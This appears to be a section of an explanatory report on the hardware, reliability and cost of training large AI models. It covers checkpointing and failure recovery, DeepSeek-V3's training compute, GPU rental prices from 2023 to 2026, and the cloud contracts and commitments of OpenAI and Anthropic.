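Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56 hours. On average, each interruption lost 59 minutes of progress since the last checkpoint, and reloading the model and data took another 33 minutes.

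Lablup used its data to work out how often to save. Suppose saving takes time δ, the developer saves once every T, and failures come once every M on average. Saving takes up δ/T of the time, and a failure wastes half an interval on average, which adds T/2M. The total is lowest when

T = √(2δM)

When saving a checkpoint takes 18 seconds and failures average 56 hours apart, saving every 45 minutes loses the least time. For most of the training, Upstage saved every 2.2 hours and lost 2.2 percent of the time to saving and to redoing work after failures, compared with 1.3 percent at the best interval. With the same save time and Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval would be about 10 minutes.

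Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all absences from large jobs, mostly because operators suspected they were slow and excluded them. The cluster had only three spares, so a few more absences could prevent training altogether. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed some GPU licenses, so too few servers were available and automatic restarts failed for hours.

Automatic restarts worked in only four of 12 cases. One job failed 30 times in a row because restarting couldn't fix the underlying fault. When automatic restarts worked, median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery. Four successes are too few to measure the difference well, and Lablup sells the restart software.

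Other problems appeared only at full size. Loading the training data took more than eight hours on 60 servers, though tests on two to four servers had gone smoothly. The companies had to compare data from the model software, the scheduler, the network and the storage system to find the cause. All 60 servers were making many small, scattered requests at once, which overloaded the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After the companies reorganized the files and adjusted the storage system, loading took less than eight minutes.

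### Keeping 100,000 GPUs running

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, and that restarting the whole job would take 10 minutes. If the job restarted after every failure, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, would go to training. The real share would be lower, because each restart also means repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

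Restarts take longer on large clusters partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to each other. Reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

Meta's solution uses the fact that data parallelism already keeps several full copies of the model. In its test, 98,304 H100s held 12 copies, with 8,192 GPUs each. When a GPU fails:

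1. The other copies stop receiving data from the failed one. After 60 seconds they drop it, repeat the step if necessary and continue with 11 copies.
2. The failed copy gets a replacement server and restarts by itself.
3. It fetches the current parameters and optimizer data from the healthy copies while they train on the next batch.
4. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same total as the others and makes the same update, so all 12 copies match again.

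With this method, Meta calculates, the whole cluster would stop for only 3 of the 10 minutes. For the other 7 it would run at 11/12 of its speed, which gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent

Meta ran only one brief test of this at full scale, and the measured pauses were longer. Dropping the failed copy took three minutes and readmitting it took another 100 seconds, which would bring useful time to about 71 percent. Half of the first delay came from a software bug and a feature that smooths out changes in power use. By the time it published, Meta had fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay, but it hadn't repeated the test.

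The gain also depends heavily on the failure rate. The 18-minute estimate implies almost three times as many failures per GPU as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. At the Meta job's failure rate, the old method would already reach about 80 percent and the new one about 93 percent.

When a copy is missing, some updates use less data. To check whether this harms the model, Meta trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 H100s and repeatedly removed up to three copies. The loss fluctuated for a while but ended at about the same level as in training without failures. It is uncertain whether the same holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

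The 98,304 GPUs were in four nearby buildings. Meta connected the top layer of switches in each building directly to those in the others, but full-speed traffic between buildings would have needed 2.8 times the capacity of these links. Messages between buildings took about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only gradients between buildings. The copies still synchronized at every step, unlike in DiLoCo. Each GPU ran at about 450 trillion FLOP/s, the same as without the new method.

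### Traffic from other tenants

Many customers of a shared cluster have their own GPUs but use the same network. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this sharing by running many training-like jobs at once on up to 2,400 GPUs. Their program sends the same messages as real training but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses.

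Job placement had a large effect on running time. On JUPITER, a German supercomputer with Hopper GPUs, jobs with 224 GPUs spread across the network took about 15 percent longer when other jobs were running. When the scheduler kept groups of four servers on the same switch, the slowdown fell to 5 percent. On Leonardo, an Italian system with A100s and half the network bandwidth, jobs using expert parallelism on about a thousand GPUs took 65 percent longer on average when the scheduler scattered them over more than 10 sections of the machine. Raffi and colleagues saw no such slowdown when jobs stayed within three sections.

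Jobs inside a single NVL72 rack hardly affected one another. Nearly all slowed by less than 1.5 percent, since traffic stayed on NVLink.

These results probably overstate the effect on real training. The timed pauses were set as if GPUs computed at their peak rate, but in one comparison a real training program took about 2.5 times as long. Slower computation leaves more time to send data in the background. On the other hand, all the large systems were public supercomputers, and earlier research cited by Raffi and colleagues found more network interference in commercial clouds. A customer who rents a whole cluster with its own network avoids this interference.

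### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports the computing time for each stage and multiplies it by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
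|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main stage took 54 days. The total covers only this model's official training, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the training of the DeepSeek-R1 model whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up roughly 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research and development computing would have cost $25 million to $56 million at the same price.

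DeepSeek-V3 used few GPU-hours mainly because it needed less computation. The 6ND rule, counting only the 37 billion active parameters, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main training stage, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total. Dividing by the GPU-hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, somewhat below Llama 3's 380 to 430 trillion. That is 35 percent of the H800's BF16 peak, which is the same as the H100's, or 17 percent of its FP8 peak. The true speed was a little higher because the calculation leaves out part of the attention computation.

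That speed is still impressive for a mixture-of-experts model on restricted hardware, because tokens must constantly travel between servers. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software and arranged the pipeline so that GPUs computed while data was moving. It also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which would have caused heavy traffic inside each server, where the H800's links are slower than the H100's. Between servers, DeepSeek's H800 clusters have 400-gigabit InfiniBand, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the same rate as Microsoft's H100 servers. The run shows that good engineering can work around slower links, but without a comparable H100 run, nobody can tell how much the restriction slowed training.

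DeepSeek-V3 is also the best public evidence that FP8 works at full scale. DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept attention, normalization and the parts that choose experts in higher precision. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two further precautions. Each group of 128 values, or each 128 × 128 block, had its own scaling factor, much as smaller blocks do in MXFP8. The GPUs moved running totals into a 32-bit format after every 128 products, because rounding errors build up in long sums.

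DeepSeek compared FP8 and BF16 on two smaller models, and the relative error stayed below 0.25 percent, according to a survey titled *DeepSeek* (2025). In the full run, the loss never jumped beyond recovery and, unlike Meta with OPT, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The finished model performed about as well as GPT-4o on many tests. Because nobody trained the full model again in BF16 for comparison, a small loss of quality from FP8 could have gone unnoticed, but these results rule out a serious one.

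### What developers leave out

DeepSeek and Meta chose which figures to publish, and both gain from appearing efficient. Meta's 54 days cover only part of the Llama 3 run, which would take 67 days on 16,384 GPUs at 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, even without interruptions. Developers also rarely describe large runs they abandoned, so the published records probably make training look more reliable than it is. Cloud providers see more of the failures, and *Unicron* (2024) reports that 43.4 percent of the most resource-intensive jobs on Alibaba Cloud ended abnormally.

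The leading closed laboratories have released very few records of their large training runs. Google has estimated that silent data corruption occurs every week or two when it trains Gemini (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). It has also written that its system can continue with fewer TPUs after a local failure, but Salpekar and colleagues found no further details. Outsiders studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's runs usually have to use utilization and failure rates from Meta's and DeepSeek's instead.

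## Rental prices and the cost of a training run

Cloud customers pay by the GPU-hour, so a newer chip makes a training run cheaper if its speed rises by a larger factor than its price. In 2023, CoreWeave charged 2.15 times as much for an H100 as for an A100. The H100's measured BF16 speed was about 2.2 times the A100's, so a run cost almost the same on either chip. If both chips had reached their peak BF16 speeds, the H100 would have been 3.2 times as fast and clearly cheaper to use.

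### A GPT-3-sized run at 2023 prices

The cost of a run is

cost = C / (peak rate × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where C is the training compute and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 40 percent utilization, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 701,000 hours on A100s or 221,000 on H100s. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H100 Compared to A100 for Training GPT Large Language Models* (2023) gives CoreWeave's prices as $2.21 an hour for the A100 and $4.76 for the H100.

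| | Speedup | GPU-hours | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 1 | 701,000 | $1.55 million | |
| H100, same share of peak | 3.2 | 221,000 | $1.05 million | 32% |
| H100, FP8 as measured | 3.0 | 234,000 | $1.11 million | 28% |
| H100, BF16 as measured | 2.2 | 319,000 | $1.52 million | 2% |

The second row assumes that both chips reach 40 percent of their peak, but in practice the H100 usually reaches a lower share than the A100. At a speedup of 2.2, switching to the H100 saves only about $30,000, but it shortens the run on 1,024 chips from 29 days to 13. All these figures assume that nothing breaks. Losses like those in Meta's Llama 3 run would raise costs and times by up to about a tenth.

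Some clouds charged a larger premium for the H100. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Azure's eight-GPU H100 servers cost about three times as much as its A100 servers. At that ratio, FP8 training would have cost about the same on either chip, and BF16 training a third more on the H100. In the paper's database tests, a single A100 server handled 1.72 times as many queries per dollar as an H100 server. That implies the H100 server was about 1.7 times as fast, close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths.

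### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rents since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, specialist clouds and marketplaces, combined with a survey of contract prices. The firm also publishes the middle half of the prices in its survey:

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
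|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The typical price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Before late 2025, most of the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for inference, especially from coding agents and image and video generation. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed or dropped planned clusters. AI laboratories renewed their existing H100 contracts, which kept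 those chips off the market.

The composite index hardly moved during this rise, probably because it gives the most weight to hyperscalers and because providers usually hold posted on-demand prices steady for months while the share of GPUs in use goes up and down. By February 2026 SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so new customers couldn't get the last posted price.

Posted prices rose later in the year. Nebius charged $2.95 an hour for an on-demand H100 in May and $4.50 from October 1, 53 percent more, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*. On Ornn, a trading platform for computing, the H100 price rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in early September. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) links this rise to shortages of newer chips and notes that the price swung widely during those 30 days.

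The GPU rental market showed signs of weakening by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) cites another price series in which the H100's rental price was still rising, by 2.1 percent in a week to $2.95.

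### Why price indices disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a transaction index of $2.74 an hour with a median advertised rate of $3.53, both from mid-October. The 221,000 H100-hours in the example would cost $605,000 at the index rate and $780,000 at the advertised rate.

The $2.74 comes from completed rentals at specialist clouds, and larger rentals count for more. The $3.53 is the midpoint of 36 on-demand listings from 34 providers, so a small provider's listing counts as much as a large one's, even if nobody rents at that price. Customers who rent many GPUs usually negotiate, which lowers the transaction index further.

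The type of provider matters even more. *AquiLLM* (2026) found on-demand H100s at $2 to $3.50 from specialist clouds in September 2026 and at $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. *Spotlight* (2026) reports an average of $10.08 across Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June, but only $2.87 for spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. A training run can use spot capacity if it saves checkpoints often.

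A100 prices vary just as much. *PocketRL* (2026) lists the same 80 GB version at $1.03 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai and $3.19 at Lambda. An H100 at $3.10 an hour would be more expensive for BF16 training than the A100 at $1.03, but cheaper than the A100 at $3.19 even if it were no faster. A comparison of the two chips should therefore take both prices from the same source.

### The same run at late-2026 prices

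Silicon Data, which publishes daily price indices for computing, put the H100 at $3.10 and the A100 at $1.64 on November 21, 2026. Both prices appear in Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The price ratio is 1.89, down from 2.15 at CoreWeave in 2023, so the H100 now saves more:

| | GPU-hours | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 701,000 | $1.15 million | |
| H100, same share of peak | 221,000 | $0.68 million | 40% |
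| H100, FP8 as measured | 234,000 | $0.72 million | 37% |
| H100, BF16 as measured | 319,000 | $0.99 million | 14% |

List prices from Massed Compute, a small provider, support this. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives $2.73 for the H100 and $1.38 for the A100, a ratio of 1.98. At that ratio, the saving in BF16 would be 10 percent.

The same rule helps explain why customers still rent H100s. Silicon Data listed the newer B200 at $6.94, or 2.24 times the H100's price. In MLPerf, Blackwell GPUs were at first 2.2 times as fast as Hopper GPUs, and later 3 times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic and better software. Moving to the B200 might therefore save a developer about a quarter of the cost with 4-bit arithmetic, but might save nothing without it.

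### Estimates for frontier models

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made the most detailed public estimates of what earlier frontier runs cost. Their preferred method charges each run for the value that its hardware loses during training:

cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from the rate at which performance per dollar improves with newer chips. This improvement makes an existing chip lose about 28 percent of its value each year.

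An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply that price by 1.66 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, which gives about $30,600. By their formula, a new A100 loses $1.13 of value per hour, so the GPT-3 example would cost about $0.79 million plus electricity, compared with $1.55 million to rent. Across the models they studied, estimates from rental prices were also about twice as high on average as estimates from this method.

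Rental prices cover the provider's profit, its buildings and the hours when nobody rents the chips. Cottier and colleagues' hardware method leaves out the buildings and their staff. The researchers consider this method closer than rental prices to what large developers pay, because those developers usually own their chips or negotiate a private price.

The researchers checked both methods against the known cost of training OPT-175B. Meta's logbook recorded 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The simpler rental method gave $1.5 million, which was closer than the hardware method's $0.7 million. The researchers expect their hardware-based estimates for models trained on GPUs to be accurate only within a factor of three or four.

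"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra's $30 million. On average, 44 percent of the cost of a final run went to the accelerators, 29 percent to the rest of the servers, 17 percent to the network and 9 percent to energy. Across 41 frontier models, the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If this continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because the paper's two methods, one based on the cost of owning the hardware and the other on cloud rental prices, gave nearly the same rate.

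Most newer public figures cover whole companies rather than single training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Anthropic's final runs that year together cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If half of this goes to research and development, as in 2025, and final runs still take a tenth of that half, they would cost $2.5 billion in total. A single $1 billion run is therefore plausible in 2026, roughly in line with Cottier and colleagues' trend. But the one-tenth share is an estimate for 2024, and reinforcement learning has since changed how developers train models.

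Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The formula from the GPT-3 example gives a wide range of costs even when the training compute is known. Denain and Wu assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilization of 15 to 35 percent, so GPT-3's training compute would cost between $0.4 million and $1.8 million on H800s. They assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, which makes each useful operation more expensive. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 also depends on its assumed rent of $2 an hour. At $3.10, the same GPU-hours would cost $8.6 million.

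### Experiments, staff and failed runs

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that the total computing for a model, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, this raised the hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Epoch AI's company-wide figures imply a much larger multiple, partly because they cover more than the work on one model.

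Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the four models' development cost. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each person listed on a paper spent on the model.

Company accounts allow a partial check. Epoch AI divides total expenses as follows:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
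|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from published accounts, and the Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections. Staff accounted for 25 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D computing at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. These shares are slightly below Cottier and colleagues' range, even though they include employees who don't do research.

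The cost of failures is hard to separate from other costs. The $1.98 million for OPT-175B covers 33 days of training. At the same hourly rate, renting the cluster for the whole two-month run would have cost about $3.6 million. Meta's team estimated that the total cost, including experiments and failures, was roughly twice that of the final run.

### Renting or buying

Buying the hardware for a training run costs far more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million, 20 times their figure for the final run. The chips kept most of their value after training, but someone had to buy them before it could start.

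*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models the cost of owning an eight-GPU server. The paper doesn't name the GPU, but the server's 10.2 kilowatts match Nvidia's H100 server. With its assumptions, the yearly cost works out roughly as follows:

| | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Server, network and storage | $336,000 over five years at 9.33% interest | $87,000 |
| Operations | 3.5% of the purchase price | $12,000 |
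| Space and power capacity | $150 per kilowatt per month | $20,000 |
| Total | | $119,000 |

That is $1.70 per GPU for every hour of the year, used or not. If the GPUs are busy 70 percent of the time, each useful hour costs about $2.40, and at 50 percent it costs $3.40. Electricity adds at most about $0.20.

Buying is cheaper than renting on demand at $3.10 if the GPUs are busy more than about 55 percent of the time. At the hyperscalers' average of $10.08, the threshold falls to 17 percent. A company that trains one model and then stops should usually rent, but buying makes more sense for one that can fill the gaps between runs with experiments and inference.

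Customers who reserve capacity get a lower rate but pay for every hour of the contract and, in SemiAnalysis' data, typically pay 25 percent in advance. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour cost no more than owning and left the provider with the risk that the chip would lose value. By March 2026, the rate was $2.35, and owning was cheaper if the chip stayed useful for five years.

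Customers who commit for longer generally pay less. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, while several five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s. At that ratio, the short contracts come to about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year ones to $2.30 to $4.45, though the contracts cover several kinds of chip.

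### How long chips keep their value

An owner's profit depends heavily on how many years the chips can be profitably rented out. With a three-year life and the other assumptions unchanged, the server above would cost $2.36 per GPU-hour instead of $1.70. With a six-year life, it would cost $1.54. At the one-year contract price of October 2025, only an owner who assumed a long life would have expected a profit.

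The assumed useful life of a GPU also affects reported earnings. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 GPU over six years subtracts $5,000 a year from its profits, while one that uses three years subtracts $10,000. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were assuming lives that were too long, which made their profits look bigger. Many financial analysts also criticized six-year schedules.

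Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in 2026 that Nvidia's computing hardware is durable, productive and in high demand for rental. Ornn similarly noted that the H100's price was rising when ordinary depreciation would have lowered it. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates as two or three years earlier, and that some contracts now run through 2028, six years after the chip's release. Nvidia, Ornn and SemiAnalysis all do business in this market, just as Burry stood to gain from falling share prices.

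Rental prices give each side some support. One-year H100 rents fell about 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025, somewhat less than Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate implies. By April 2026 they had recovered to about twice the level implied by that rate. The A100 is a better test of whether GPUs have a long life, because more than six years after its release it still rented for $1.64.

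But the recovery happened during a shortage, and customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones. If the oversupply that The Information describes continues, H100 rents could fall again.

A chip can also last six years and still lose most of its value early. At Cottier and colleagues' rate, it would lose 62 percent of its value in three years, while a six-year schedule with equal yearly charges would subtract only 50 percent. Early profits would then be overstated, as Burry argues, even if the chip earned rent for as long as its owner expected.

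## Contracts, filings and competition inquiries on rented clusters

Leading AI developers sign contracts for computing capacity years before they use it. By November 2026, Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $900.9 billion. Some of its largest suppliers also own shares in it and sell rival models. Stock-market filings are the best public evidence on these contracts, because a company that misleads investors about its obligations risks legal penalties.

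### What a cloud provider supplies

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the site as having more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, twice what an H100 uses at full power. The rest goes to the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling.

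The provider also builds a network between servers and storage that is fast enough to supply training data and save checkpoints. It keeps technicians and spare servers on site to deal with frequent failures. It has to guard the machines because a thief could carry GPT-3's parameters out on a portable drive.

Finally, the provider supplies capital. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and they borrow the money for them against Anthropic's promise to pay. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases.

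Most cloud customers rent a much simpler product called a virtual machine, which is a share of a server that software makes behave like a separate computer. The provider can put several customers on one server, move them between servers, and re-rent the space within minutes when a customer leaves.

A dedicated training cluster gives one customer thousands of whole servers on the same fast network for months or years. The provider can't spread the servers around the data center without slowing the job. If the customer leaves, the provider has thousands of idle GPUs, and few other customers need that many at once. Providers therefore want long contracts for clusters of this size, especially when they have built one for a single customer.

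### Microsoft's clusters for OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built solely for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a 400-gigabit network connection for each GPU server. Each A100 server Microsoft offered later that year had four times that network capacity.

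Brown and colleagues wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, but did not say how many GPUs it used. Narayanan and colleagues' figure of roughly 10,000 matches the size of the whole cluster, so OpenAI may have used fewer.

OpenAI published nothing about the hardware behind GPT-4. In March 2023 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had connected tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI, probably for more than several hundred million dollars. The usual figure of about 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the cluster's cost at $800 million, but they assumed about the same number of chips, so their figure doesn't confirm the estimate.

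Microsoft has been even less specific about later models. At a conference in May 2024, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave no numbers and instead compared the machines for GPT-3, GPT-4 and the next model to a shark, an orca and a whale.

| System | Size | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI supercomputer, 2020 | 10,000 GPUs | Disclosed |
| GPT-4's cluster, 2022 | About 25,000 A100s | Outside estimate |
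| Eagle, 2023 | 14,400 H100s | Disclosed, but not tied to a particular OpenAI model |
| GB300 cluster for OpenAI, 2025 | More than 4,600 GPUs | Disclosed, for inference |
| Fairwater data center, Wisconsin | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Microsoft's announced plan |

Even the disclosed figures describe machines rather than training runs. For GPT-5.2, for example, the types of chip are public but the number isn't.

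### How OpenAI gained other suppliers

Microsoft's exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider weakened in steps. In 2024 the press reported complaints inside OpenAI that Microsoft couldn't provide enough computing power. That June, with Microsoft's agreement, OpenAI began using Oracle's data centers as an extension of Azure.

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a company, and in return OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company. An amendment in April 2026 let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud.

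| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | March to September 2025 |
| Oracle | $300 billion over about five years, according to press reports | 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, later raised by $100 billion | November 2025 and February 2026 |

OpenAI also rents from Google, its competitor. When OpenAI and Amazon expanded their contract in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so OpenAI now has a second supplier that is also a major shareholder.

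OpenAI went from one cloud provider to at least five in six years. Microsoft lost its exclusive position but gained a very large contract, which suggests that both companies had bargaining power.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, ahead of its planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of this was for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. The money pays for research as well as for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on running Claude for customers.

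Reports of the total vary widely because they count different obligations, and because Anthropic kept signing and enlarging contracts:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing, October 26 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases, October 26 |
| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, November 10 |

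The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of it, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030.

The amended prospectus of November 2 gives the terms for the three largest clouds. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists them:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
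|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays any shortfall; can cancel only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Can cancel after a breach by Microsoft, or cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

If Anthropic used only $100 billion of computing from Google by 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion. Most of its own customers have no such obligation. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice.

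Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the $70.7 billion it owes in the 12 months after September 2026. The amount owed is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its ability to make later payments depends on growth. Anthropic told investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

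About a quarter of the $895.4 billion is less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion belongs to contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, a site or regulatory approval.

### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX became a cloud provider through xAI, Musk's AI company, which it absorbed in February 2026. Its contract with Anthropic has grown quickly:

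| Source of the terms | Amount | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, about $45 billion in all | After three months |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, September | Up to $84.5 billion | For most of the capacity, but no start date reported |
| Anthropic's public prospectus, October | Up to $120.5 billion, about $3.1 billion a month | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

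The September terms come from a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Reuters also reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, with SpaceX the main exception.

The widely quoted "at least $389.9 billion" therefore appears to add a maximum, SpaceX's $120.5 billion, to minimums for the other suppliers. Without SpaceX, the total is $269.4 billion, close to the $276.2 billion of minimums for the other three suppliers a week later. If either side gave notice as early as possible, one SpaceX agreement would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would cost $18.6 billion.

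Both Anthropic and SpaceX can use the notice period to end the arrangement. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company could easily find other customers for the capacity, or use it for its own models. They had a reason to stress this, because they were arguing that SpaceX didn't depend on the contracts and so didn't have to publish them.

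SpaceX's later results make that claim harder to accept. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites Bloomberg's report that the customer is Anthropic. Google, another large tenant, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, but losing Anthropic would still greatly reduce SpaceX's revenue.

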